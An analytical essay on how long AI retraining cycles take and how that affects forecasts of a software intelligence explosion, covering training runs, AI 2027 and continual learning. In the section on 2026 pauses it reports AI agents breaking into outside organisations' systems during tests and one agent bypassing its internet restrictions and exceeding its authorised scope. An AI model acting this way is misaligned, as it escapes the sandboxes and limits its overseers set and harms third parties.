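Once the feedback is strong enough to speed up research, the pace depends on how quickly one model follows another. In the fixed-wait calculation, six cycles gave the same very large gain whether they took a year and a half or six years. A real retraining cycle has five parts: research and small experiments, pretraining, post-training, testing, and putting the new model to use in the company's own research. Developers have published how long some training runs took, but they disclose much less about the other parts.

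### What has to wait for what

Some parts of a cycle can only run in sequence. Engineers cannot post-train a model until pretraining has produced a base model, and they cannot run a final safety test until they have the final weights. They also have to settle most of the recipe before pretraining starts, since redesigning the network partway would waste much of the run.

Much of the rest overlaps. Researchers keep looking for improvements during a training run, with help from the previous model. Other staff can write practice tasks and graders before the base model exists, or test checkpoints before training ends. The company can also use the new model internally before releasing it, as OpenAI did with early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex.

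Reflection, which publishes its models' weights, describes the research stage in unusual detail in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers tested every proposed change to the pretraining recipe on a "ladder" of increasingly large models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses to process any one token), compared with 23.4 billion for Beam itself. They kept a change only if it reliably saved computation across the ladder, and they treated differences of less than 5% as noise. Periodically they combined many changes and trained the next size up, which showed whether the changes worked together and how they would affect post-training.

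The ladder takes little computation compared with the final run. Each model on it trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so the computation rises with the square of the model's size. A 6-billion-parameter model therefore needs about a fifteenth of the computation of the final one, which would take less than two days on the chips Reflection used for Beam. So the trials need not take months, and the length of the research stage depends more on how many ideas researchers have to try and how many chips they can spare. The 5% threshold is a separate problem, because it would hide a recipe change that saved 1% unless that change was tested together with others.

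A better pretraining recipe also can't be used until the next run begins, and that wait can be longer than the run itself. Suppose a developer starts a pretraining run once a year, the run takes three months, and post-training and testing take another month and a half. A discovery made just before a run starts reaches a working model after four and a half months, while one made just after the start takes sixteen and a half. The average is ten and a half months, of which pretraining takes only three.

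In this example, halving the length of the run would shorten the average wait by 14%, but starting a run every six months would shorten it by 29%. The more frequent runs would double the computing used for full-size training. A company like OpenAI might have room for this, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing for final runs in 2024.

### Months for a new base, weeks for an update

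In March 2025 Davidson estimated that training a leading model took about three months, and published figures for that period support the estimate. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so xAI must have kept the run short by using more and faster chips. That is some evidence that developers can speed up training with more and better hardware. It is weaker evidence that they could train the *same* model in a fraction of the time, because each update of a larger model involves more work that can be divided among the chips.

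Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 chips. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a hundredth of Epoch's figure for Grok 3. The largest companies do not publish how long their current runs take, and Beam's run is too small to be a good guide.

A developer that already has a base model can skip pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1-Zero by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes. That run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, a little over eight days, according to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The improved model R1, whose training alternated RL with example answers, took about 80 hours on the same chips. DeepSeek had first tried the approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, and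 the results gave it the confidence to scale up. These figures leave out the time its researchers spent developing the method, but they show that the training itself can take days.

Updates have since grown. Beam's main RL run lasted four weeks on about 10,500 chips, longer than its pretraining. If all those chips worked throughout, the run used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. Reflection found that Beam's abilities kept improving as the company added RL computing, with no sign of a plateau, which gives developers a reason to run RL for longer.

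| Run | What it trained | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A new model | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | A new model | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | A new model | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | A new model | 90 days |
| Beam, pretraining | A new, much smaller base | Under 28 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | An existing base, by RL | About 8 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | An existing base, by RL and example answers | About 3 days |
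| Beam, main RL run | The new base, by RL | About 28 days |

RL is also harder to speed up with extra chips. In *PEARL* (2026), a paper on making RL faster, a small model practised software repairs. Its attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many chips as the weight updates. Many developers now overlap attempts and updates, so some chips keep making attempts with slightly outdated weights while others compute the next update.

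Reflection did this with 110,000 attempts running at once and could send out new weights in 12 seconds. Beam made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, so an average attempt lasted at most about 45 minutes, which left time for about 900 one after another. If each task took eight hours, only 84 would fit one after another in the same four weeks, and if each took a day, only 28. More chips would not increase the number of attempts that can run in sequence, where the model can build on what it learned from earlier ones. Research tasks often take days, so training a model to do research this way could make post-training longer.

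### How often new models arrive

Davidson's other 2025 baseline was a gap of one to two years between releases of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time). On those figures, training took up between an eighth and a quarter of the gap, so even instant training would only have shortened a one-year cycle to nine months.

Releases now come much more often. Anthropic's Opus line went from 4.5 in November 2025 to 5 in July 2026 in four steps, through versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, September 2026) reported a fifth step on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. It released at least GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between, so the average gap was no more than ten weeks.

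The difference between ten weeks and Davidson's one to two years does not show that the cycle has become five or ten times shorter, because neither company routinely discloses which releases rest on a new pretraining run and which update an existing base. Version numbers are a weak clue, since companies choose them partly for marketing. Releases two months apart could come from frequent post-training of one base or from several overlapping pretraining runs.

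The steps also differ in size. By the rule of seven index points per tripling, the one-point gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 corresponds to about 17% more effective training compute. Six such steps in a year would multiply effective compute by 2.6, whereas better algorithms and growth in chips already multiply it by 12 or more a year. Releasing models twice as often, with half the gain each time, does not speed up a developer's progress.

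Frequent updates do help with discoveries that post-training can use. If a developer starts an update every two months and spends a month on RL and two weeks on testing, a new grader or set of practice tasks takes two and a half months on average to reach a working model. A new pretraining recipe took ten and a half months in the earlier example. The length of the cycle therefore depends on how much of the remaining progress can come through post-training, and the companies publish too little to settle that.

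### Starting from a hundred-day run

Davidson's rough note for Forethought also contains simple spreadsheet models of a software-only intelligence explosion. He imagines that AI has just become able to do all AI research, after a training run of 100 days and 10²⁹ operations. Software then doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. He compares two cases:

- Without retraining, all the computing goes to research, and every improvement takes effect at once.
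- With retraining, half of the computing goes to research and half to further training of the existing model. Later training counts for more because the methods have improved, and the AI's productivity rises in step with the total effective training compute.

The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good, which in practice means until some limit outside the model stops it.

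| Software doublings per doubling of pace | Equivalent *r* | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The note labels the first column differently for its two sets of results. For the 100-day results, the label is the number of software doublings needed for the pace of progress to double. For the 30-day results, it is the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, which is *r*. Only the first label fits, because progress is slowest where the number is largest, and a large *r* would make progress fast.

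The growth model confirms this. If the pace doubles after *N* software doublings, the time to infinity is *N·d*/ln 2, where *d* is the initial doubling time, and the equivalent *r* is *N*/(*N* − 1). Davidson used initial doubling times of 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5 months for the four rows. The formula gives 8.7, 5.2, 3.2 and 1.1 months without retraining, close to his 8, 5, 3 and 1.3. If 4.3 were *r* rather than *N*, the first figure would be under three months. The bottom row is fast partly because its initial doubling time is only 0.5 months.

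Retraining that starts from a 100-day run makes everything take three to three and a half times as long. In Davidson's theoretical argument, retraining added only a fifth to the time, because developers gradually shorten their runs before AI takes over all the research.

That first run slows the acceleration because the AI's abilities depend on a large stock of past training. Further training raises the stock from 1 × 10²⁹ effective operations to only 1.6 × 10²⁹ after 60 days and 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days. Research therefore speeds up little in the first two months. By day 200 the stock has grown thirteenfold according to Davidson's table but a hundredfold according to his text, which is another reason to treat the figures as approximate.

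Part of the slowdown comes from splitting the computing rather than from waiting. The case with retraining has only half as much computing for research, and in the growth model halving research effort doubles every time in the third column, which alone would give 16, 10, 6 and 2.6 months. The results for a 30-day run are 16, 10 and 3.2 months, so the split explains nearly all of that slowdown. With a 100-day run, a slowdown of about 1.7-fold remains after accounting for the split. A developer need not divide its computing equally, and a better division might reduce the slowdown.

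The spreadsheets also assume more favorable conditions than a developer would have with a succession of frozen models. In them, the existing model trains continuously, past training never loses its value, and each gain reaches the AI workforce immediately. A company that replaced its model every few months would also have periods between replacements when the models it was using did not improve. Ege Erdil, another researcher, built a version in which the developer has to train every new model from scratch. Davidson links to it without reporting its results, but progress should be slower at first, because each new model has to match the original 10²⁹ training operations before it is any better than the old one.

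Other omissions make the spreadsheets too pessimistic. Davidson leaves out gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently, some of which need only a short new training run or none. He concludes that an explosion within ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or these gains are large. Post-training has since become a larger part of how companies improve their models, so the exception for large gains is more important than it looked in 2025.

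### When a shorter run produces a better model

When methods improve quickly, a long training run wastes computing because it starts with methods that are out of date by the time it ends. The gradual shortening of runs that Davidson assumes in his theoretical argument may therefore give up less capability for speed than it seems to.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, has a fixed set of chips, and has to use the methods available on the day the run starts. A run of length *L* does computation in proportion to *L*, but starting earlier means using worse methods. If efficiency grows at a rate *g*, the effective compute at the end is proportional to

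*L·e^(−gL)*

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Until *L* reaches that length, an extra day of training adds more than a day's improvement in methods would, but after that the developer does better to wait for better methods.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and that the computing a developer gets for its money grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Together these give *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 a year, so the longest worthwhile run is 0.715 of a year, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI reports the same central figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expected them to reach this limit around May 2027. The limit is sensitive to the assumptions, and Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* found that the best run probably lasts less than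 three months if the developer cannot upgrade its hardware partway through.

So companies today still have reasons to make runs longer, but faster software progress would favor shorter ones. If software doubles every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheets, and the stock of chips is fixed, *g* is 0.69 a month and the best run lasts 44 days. A 100-day run ending on the same date would have about a third less effective compute than the 44-day run. If software doubled every week, the best run would last ten days.

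This strengthens the case that cycles would shrink during an acceleration, because developers would shorten their runs even if they cared only about capability. Shorter runs also avoid some of the trouble with splitting training across more chips, since the developer uses the same chips for fewer days. But the calculation applies to runs that start from scratch, and it ignores improvements that engineers can install mid-run, such as a faster kernel. It also covers only the training run, and the other parts of the cycle may not shrink with it.

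### Testing and the pauses of 2026

Testing may be the hardest part to shorten, since every generation needs a new round. Besides doing its own checks, Reflection had outside firms, including Gray Swan and Irregular, test Beam before deployment. If testing takes two weeks per generation, a company that tests one generation before it begins the next can complete at most 26 cycles a year, however fast its training becomes. A fixed minimum like this also prevents an unlimited number of cycles from fitting into a finite time, even if each cycle is shorter than the last.

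For the feedback loop, the relevant testing is what a model needs before it can work inside the company, which may be much less than it needs before release. A company in a hurry could put a new model to work on research after a few days of checks. But the risk begins before release. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during the companies' own tests, and both companies then interrupted some of their training.

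OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in RL training meant for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities.

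These pauses give a rough measure of how long safety problems can delay work. Two weeks is a fifth of the two-and-a-half-month wait in the example of frequent updates, but only about a twentieth of the ten and a half months for a new pretraining recipe. A single pause delays the schedule once, by at most two weeks, and by less if other work continues. A pause in every cycle would have a lasting but still modest effect. In the fixed-wait formula, if software would double every 21 days without a wait, lengthening each wait from two and a half months to three slows growth by about 9%.

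The release dates show no delay. OpenAI began rolling out Astra less than a week after its largest run resumed, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, its usual interval. However, nobody outside the companies knows when these models would otherwise have appeared, and a pause in August may delay later models.

A later pause at OpenAI went further. An agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the company would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

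The August pauses delayed some training of future models, but existing models could still help with research. Stopping tool use also removes most of that help, because a model without tools cannot run experiments or edit code. Older models and human researchers could continue, but the newest model would stop contributing to the loop until the pause ended. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

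## Do the fastest forecasts depend on models that never stop training?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of runaway AI progress. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, until December 2027, when the company reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. OpenBrain gives its best model new weights every day, so it would lose a model generation for each day of a pause like OpenAI's in September 2026. If the story works only with daily training, it is a poor guide to what a succession of frozen models could do.

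### From frequent updates to daily ones

OpenBrain starts out much like a real company. In late 2025 it is building data centres that could, in 150 days, train a model with a thousand times GPT-4's computation. Its first important model, Agent-1, is "frequently updated". For example, if the model is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice data in the obscure ones and trains Agent-1 further.

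Agent-2 follows in January 2027, "built to never really finish training". Each day OpenBrain trains it on data that the previous day's version produced, then starts using the new weights. By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three huge data centres writing training data, while two more data centres update the weights. In June OpenBrain stops launching giant training runs. AI has made its research on algorithms ten times as fast, but its supply of chips is growing only at the usual rate, so it prefers to keep applying RL to the model it has. In September Agent-4 arrives. It starts as a copy of Agent-3, and its advantage comes from more and better post-training.

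Kokotajlo explained later in 2025 that he and his co-authors had meant to show a gradual change. In their scenario, developers at first give the same model another short training run every week, and eventually every day, and a growing share of the data comes from real work. He called this a clumsy solution for early 2027 that more elegant methods replace by the middle of that year.

By the definition of a frozen model used so far, Agent-2 is frozen too. Its weights stay the same while it works, and each day a further training run produces a new generation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods for updating language models, describes the general process in one line:

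*θₖ = Uₖ(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)*

Here *θₖ* is the system after stage *k*, *Dₖ* is the data from that stage, and *Uₖ* is whatever update the developer applies, such as a change to the weights or a rewritten prompt. A stage can last a day or a year, so daily and quarterly updates differ only in degree.

How much the difference matters depends on how fast software is improving. In the fixed-wait calculation, shortening the wait from three months to one month cuts the doubling time of software from 60 days to 37. A one-week wait cuts it to 25 days, and a one-day wait cuts it to 22. Most of the benefit therefore comes before the wait gets down to a day. But the calculation assumes that the underlying speed is constant, while in the story it keeps rising.

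### A fast schedule without fast learning

Daily training shortens the retraining cycle and gives the model a way to learn on the job, but a company could get either benefit without the other. Updating the model every day on invented practice tasks would shorten the cycle without using experience from real work. Training it once a quarter on records of real work would let it learn from its job, but with a delay.

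OpenBrain depends mainly on the short cycle. Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer but weaker at choosing research directions, so OpenBrain uses its automated programmers to quickly build new tasks for practicing that skill. In a typical task, a thousand copies of the model get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research problems, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. Agent-4 also trains mostly in simulations, with some real AI research mixed in. These tasks and simulations are larger versions of the practice environments that Patel considers a waste if models will soon learn on the job.

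Agent-2 also doesn't learn the way a new employee does. A person can make a mistake once in the morning and avoid it that afternoon. Agent-2 has to wait for the next day's weights, and it needs far more examples. OpenBrain's models don't become good at learning from little data until Agent-4, which still uses computing about 4,000 times less efficiently than the human brain. By then, AI has already made OpenBrain's research on algorithms at least 25 times as fast. Most of the acceleration in the story therefore comes before the models learn at all like people.

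Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement that estimates how fast the later stages go, treat learning from little data as a possible obstacle. A superhuman coder can do all the programming in AI research, and a superhuman AI researcher can do the rest as well. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. They give a 55% chance that it will lack some skills that suitable practice tasks could teach, and a 30% chance that the gap between the two will be a scientific problem. One possibility they mention for this last case is that research requires learning from little data but engineering does not.

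They guess that people working without AI would need about five years to solve the scientific problem, with a likely range of two to 15. They also expect a superhuman coder to make progress on algorithms five times as fast and a superhuman researcher to make it 25 times as fast. If the speed-up rises smoothly from five to 25 times during the work, solving the problem would take about six months instead of five years.

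The smooth rise is questionable in this case. If the missing ability is a way of learning that current methods cannot produce, the coders may not progress beyond coding until someone finds it. The speed-up would then stay near five, and the same five years of work would take one year instead of six months. At the top of the range, 15 years of work would take three years. Patel's doubts apply here more than anywhere else in the forecast, because the coders would have to help solve the problem he thinks a poor learner will not solve. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this possibility, but they expect it to cause a delay of months.

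### Where forecasters put the training time

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate each later step in two stages. They first guess how many years people would need, without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips, and then divide by the speed-up from AI. Their figures are:

| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up from AI during the step |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times |
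| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 | 25 to 250 times |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times |

Their median for the three steps together is about one year, with very wide error margins, and they do not include a separate step for training. They focus on software because developers can use a better algorithm "almost immediately" to train better AI, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

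Dividing the human estimate by the speed-up shortens everything in it, including any time that people would have spent waiting for models to train. A 100-day training run would become 20 days at a speed-up of five, four days at 25 and less than ten hours at 250. The 20-day run is plausible, since developers can use better software to shorten their runs. A ten-hour run is only plausible if the company adds small amounts of training to an existing model, as OpenBrain does. The forecast therefore depends on the daily updates in the story, because the later steps could not go so fast with runs of several weeks.

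Davidson and Houlden (2025) explicitly include training time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They simulate AI progress after AI takes over all of AI research, with computing power held constant. Progress at first speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and then accelerates or slows down depending on *r*. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates will happen in under a year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth will.

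In their main version, training time affects only the estimate of the initial speed. A variant adds Davidson's rule that each doubling of the pace uses up one extra software doubling to shorten training runs in step with progress. The rule makes almost no difference: the chance of three years' progress within a year is 57% with it and 56% without, and the chance of ten years' progress is 19% with it and 17% without.

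One reason is that Davidson and Houlden assume strong crowding. In their median case, doubling research labour speeds up progress by only about 23%, partly because the chips for experiments do not increase. With their median *r* of 1.2, software must double 20 times for the pace of progress to double, so one more doubling hardly matters. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the number at about five, which would make an extra doubling matter more.) The rule also works in reverse. In simulations where progress is slowing, developers have time for longer runs, so progress slows less, which offsets some of the loss.

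But this variant cannot show how much delay a long first run causes, because its training runs shorten in step with progress and the model never has to catch up with a large stock of past training. That stock caused much of the delay in Davidson's spreadsheets, where starting from a 100-day run made an explosion take at least three times as long. The 57% is therefore good evidence that runs do little harm when they shorten gradually, but it is not evidence about a company that starts with long runs.

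Davidson and Houlden's median case does not need daily updates. They assume that training efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so an eightfold speed-up would make it double about every 23 days. Under the rule for the longest worthwhile run, the best run for a developer starting from scratch would then last about 33 days. Even so, they estimate very roughly that their model gives a 20% chance of progress faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. That forecast amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months, so a forecaster who assumes a large enough speed-up can get close to it with a new model about every month.

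Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since published a slower forecast for reasons that have little to do with training. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 on the median settings. The group attributes about two of the five years to weaker effects from partial automation, and about one year each to changes in other estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing to run experiments.

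The new model also makes the later stages less explosive. Once AI has automated all the research, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, if only the choice of experiments improves. In the older model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding.

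In the same publication, Kokotajlo named continual learning and learning from little data as the two most plausible limits of current methods. He was not sure that a dramatic speedup in AI research requires either one. He thought that regular updates to the weights, large stores of files and quickly built practice tasks might make up for the lack of continual learning. In this view, frequent retraining only has to replace learning on the job well enough for AI research.

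### The same story with fewer updates

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures allow a rough estimate of how their forecast would change if OpenBrain updated its model less often. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the scenario's 3.5 years for the first step and the table's figures for the other two. It assumes that OpenBrain starts training a successor on the day it deploys the superhuman coder. It also assumes that each training run takes the whole cycle and includes everything the company had found before the run began, and that each model stays fixed until the next one replaces it.

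| Length of cycle | Superhuman AI researcher at work | Vastly superhuman AI researcher at work | Superintelligence at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | after 4 months | after 8 months | after 10 months |
| One month | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Three months | 12 | 21 | 27 |

The first row is close to the scenario, in which superintelligence comes nine months after the superhuman coder. The same steps take about a year and a half with monthly updates and a little over two years with quarterly ones. If each new model could include everything found up to the day it entered use, the totals would fall to 13 and 18 months. With the scenario's starting date of March 2027, quarterly cycles would move superintelligence from the end of 2027 to between late 2028 and mid-2029. The scenario's creators thought events in 2027 might plausibly unfold up to five times more slowly than they described, so even the longest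 of these delays is within that range.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it delays every gain until there are new weights, while better scaffolding would help immediately. But it is too optimistic about how easily research findings can be combined. In the quarterly version, AI does about 70 years' worth of human research in the three months before the last training run. Nobody could test most of those findings on a full-size model before putting them all into one. Some would conflict with each other, and others would depend on the behavior of an intermediate model that nobody had trained. The real delay would probably be longer, especially in the last step.

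Some parts of the story would slow down very little if the models were frozen between updates. The hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 would still write code and run experiments. When a human researcher suggests an idea in June 2027, the AIs reply that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. A frozen model could give the same answer by checking a shared record.

Other parts of the forecast would not hold without continuous training. In March 2027, OpenBrain's researchers discover a way for a model to pass its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers instead of words, along with a better method for learning from difficult tasks. By the end of the month, 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which uses both, are at work. The first discovery changes the design of the network, and such changes usually have to wait for a new pretraining run. If Agent-3 needed a 150-day run like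 the one OpenBrain was preparing for in 2025, it would arrive in August, unless OpenBrain found a way to add the new design to an existing model. That delay is much longer than the one caused by moving from daily to monthly updates of a model whose design stays the same.

By September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. With monthly updates, its best working model would lack about four years of ordinary progress by the time it was replaced, and with quarterly updates more than 12. Research could continue at that speed for a while, but the models' abilities would fall far behind the company's knowledge.

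The race between companies would also look different. In August 2027 the leading Chinese company is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. If companies released a new model every three months, a two-month gap would be less than one generation, so the lead could depend on which company had released most recently.

Slower updates would make the models easier to check. In the story, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, and Agent-2's weights have changed daily since January. If testers needed two weeks to examine a model, OpenBrain would have replaced it many times before they finished. With quarterly updates, they could finish while the model was still in use.

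### Stacking one update on another

Leading developers released new models about every two months in 2026, an interval between those in the second and third rows of the table. They may update the versions their own staff use more often. DeepSeek's three-day training run for R1 and Claude Sonnet 5's 60-hour search for training data suggest that weekly updates are feasible.

It is less clear whether a model can go through hundreds of small updates, each built on the last, without degrading. A developer who retrains every few months can go back to an undamaged base model and train it again on everything collected since. A developer who updates daily has no time for this, so any damage accumulates.

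*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this problem on a small scale by updating Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, in stages with eight methods. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions, four changed all its weights, and two compressed information into small add-ons or temporary changes. No method did best in every setting.

In one setting, the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering finance questions, and biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but the score had fallen nearly to its starting level by the end of the biology stage. The most stable method was SDFT, in which the previous version of the model acts as a teacher and keeps the new version from changing too much. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.

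The same stability was a weakness when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that differed from one month to the next across four monthly copies of Wikipedia. On facts that had stayed the same, SDFT's score halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of RL, learned some of the changed facts, scoring on average 1.6 points above the untrained model, without losing the unchanged ones.

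But GRPO did badly when the feedback was unreliable. In a third setting, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. GRPO's accuracy fell for both past and future years, probably because it reinforced guesses that had been right by luck. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, up from roughly 50% before training.

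The fourth setting was most like a job. Agents carried out chains of tasks in an email program, where each task depended on the result of the one before. Written advice from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. Training the small model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success on the same chains from zero to 40%, but the trained model reached only 7% on ten-step chains.

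Apart from the test of written advice on the larger model, these results come from one small model with reasoning switched off and only a few stages per test. The researchers warn against reading them as a ranking of methods. Larger models may forget less. Still, a company that updated its model every day on its own research would face the conditions of these tests all at once. The model would have to learn new skills, drop outdated facts about the company's code, and judge which experiments had succeeded for good reasons. Feedback on that last task is slow and noisy, as it was with the share prices, where GRPO lost accuracy. That is a concern for OpenBrain, which relies mainly on RL, although SDPO, which the researchers also class as RL, kept its accuracy on future years.

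## What might successive retraining fail to pass on?

A faster kernel or a better training recipe passes easily from one model generation to the next because engineers can copy the file. What a model learns from months of work is harder to pass on because someone first has to turn it into training data, and some of it may reach the next model distorted or not at all.

### A million copies and a week of work

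In a 2026 interview on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the human brain learns, asked the host, Liron, to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years. They would have a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity had no outside source of data either, yet it built science, technology and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy. Byrnes thinks the models would achieve nothing comparable. They might invent a difficult mathematical concept, but he doubts they could work with it for months and build further concepts on it, because it would exist only in the context window, not in the weights.

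A reader replied in the comments that human progress over millennia does not depend on learning within one lifetime either. Each generation learns what it can and teaches the next, which starts from a better position. The reader imagined a million copies of a future Claude Opus 9 each gathering a week of experience, with the records going into the pretraining of Opus 10 a month later. Together, the copies would gather about 19,000 years of experience.

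Byrnes answered that it makes no difference whether the records are used to train Opus 10 or to train Opus 9 further. (Both produce a new model generation in the sense used here.) His doubt is about the records. He thought the most promising method would be to let the model think for a long time about what is true, then train only on its conclusion. He said this might work a little, but some conclusions would be wrong, and training would store them in the weights as confident beliefs, which would cause further mistakes. In the long run the model would get "dumber and dumber, not smarter and smarter".

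To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that each new conclusion rests on two earlier ones and is wrong if either is wrong. Even when both are right, the model makes a new mistake 5% of the time. The first generation builds on sound human knowledge, and each later one builds on the conclusions its predecessor passed on. A check before training may remove some of the wrong conclusions but never removes a right one.

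| Wrong conclusions that the check catches | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% wrong | 14% | 30% | 54% | 80% |
| Half | 2.6% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 11% | 14% |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With these numbers, errors settle at a stable level if the check catches at least about 61% of them, and keep growing if it catches fewer. The example is too pessimistic in some ways, since a conclusion with one faulty premise can still be right and later work can expose old mistakes. But it also assumes that the check works equally well in every generation, which is optimistic. If the checker is itself a model that learned the same false belief, it will miss the errors that follow from that belief, which are the most important ones to catch.

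The danger Byrnes describes is real, but whether it comes about depends on how good the checks are. A developer can also test each new generation and keep the old weights if the new ones are worse. That would prevent a steady decline in ability, though it would not produce progress.

If he is right to doubt the context window, and models can't build on a concept until it is in their weights, each generation can add only about one layer of new concepts to what it inherited. A laboratory that retrained every two months would add about six layers a year. That might still be fast, since human researchers sometimes need years to get used to one new idea.

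### Training a model on its own output

Byrnes had also claimed that training a model on its own output would cause mode collapse, a loss of variety in what the model produces. Another commenter pointed out that in the ideal case the training would have no effect.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and draws one at random accordingly. Training then adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible. If the old model produced that text, the new model's average error is

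*−Σ p(x)·log q(x)*

where *p(x)* is the probability that the old model gives to a text *x*, and *q(x)* is the probability that the new one gives it. This sum is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so no change of weights can improve on the old model. With very many samples and ideal training, the model stays exactly as it was. Its raw output teaches it nothing, but does no harm either.

The result changes with the temperature, a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the model draws a word. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, and its developer repeatedly trains it on its own samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.8. The first word's probability rises to 62% after one round, 78%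 after five and 98% after ten. Temperatures above 1 move the probabilities towards an even split.

Byrnes accepted the correction for temperature 1. He and the commenter both thought that repeated training at temperatures below 1 would push the model towards its single most likely word, but neither claimed to have proved it. The commenter doubted that this should be called "mode collapse", because raising the temperature again would recover the original probabilities. The commenter thought a real loss of variety was more plausible if a developer trains on single samples in large steps.

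All this concerns unfiltered output, and filtering changes the result. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten and a program keeps only the correct solutions, every example in the training data is correct. The new model then learns to produce solutions that the old one found only occasionally. The checker adds information that the raw samples lack, namely which solutions are correct. Even without a checker, training on final conclusions can help, because the new model can start from where the old one ended up after long thought. But the wrong conclusions then stay in the training data, which was Byrnes's worry.

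A commenter made much the same distinction in reply to Byrnes, arguing that agents doing real intellectual work can run experiments and consult people, so their results contain more than their own earlier opinions. The commenter agreed that a developer should leave out the agents' thinking, since nobody would expect a schoolchild to become a great scientist by reading the raw laboratory notebooks of a million graduate students. Those notebooks first have to be turned into papers, then reviews, and finally textbooks and exercises. AI models could do much of this editing.

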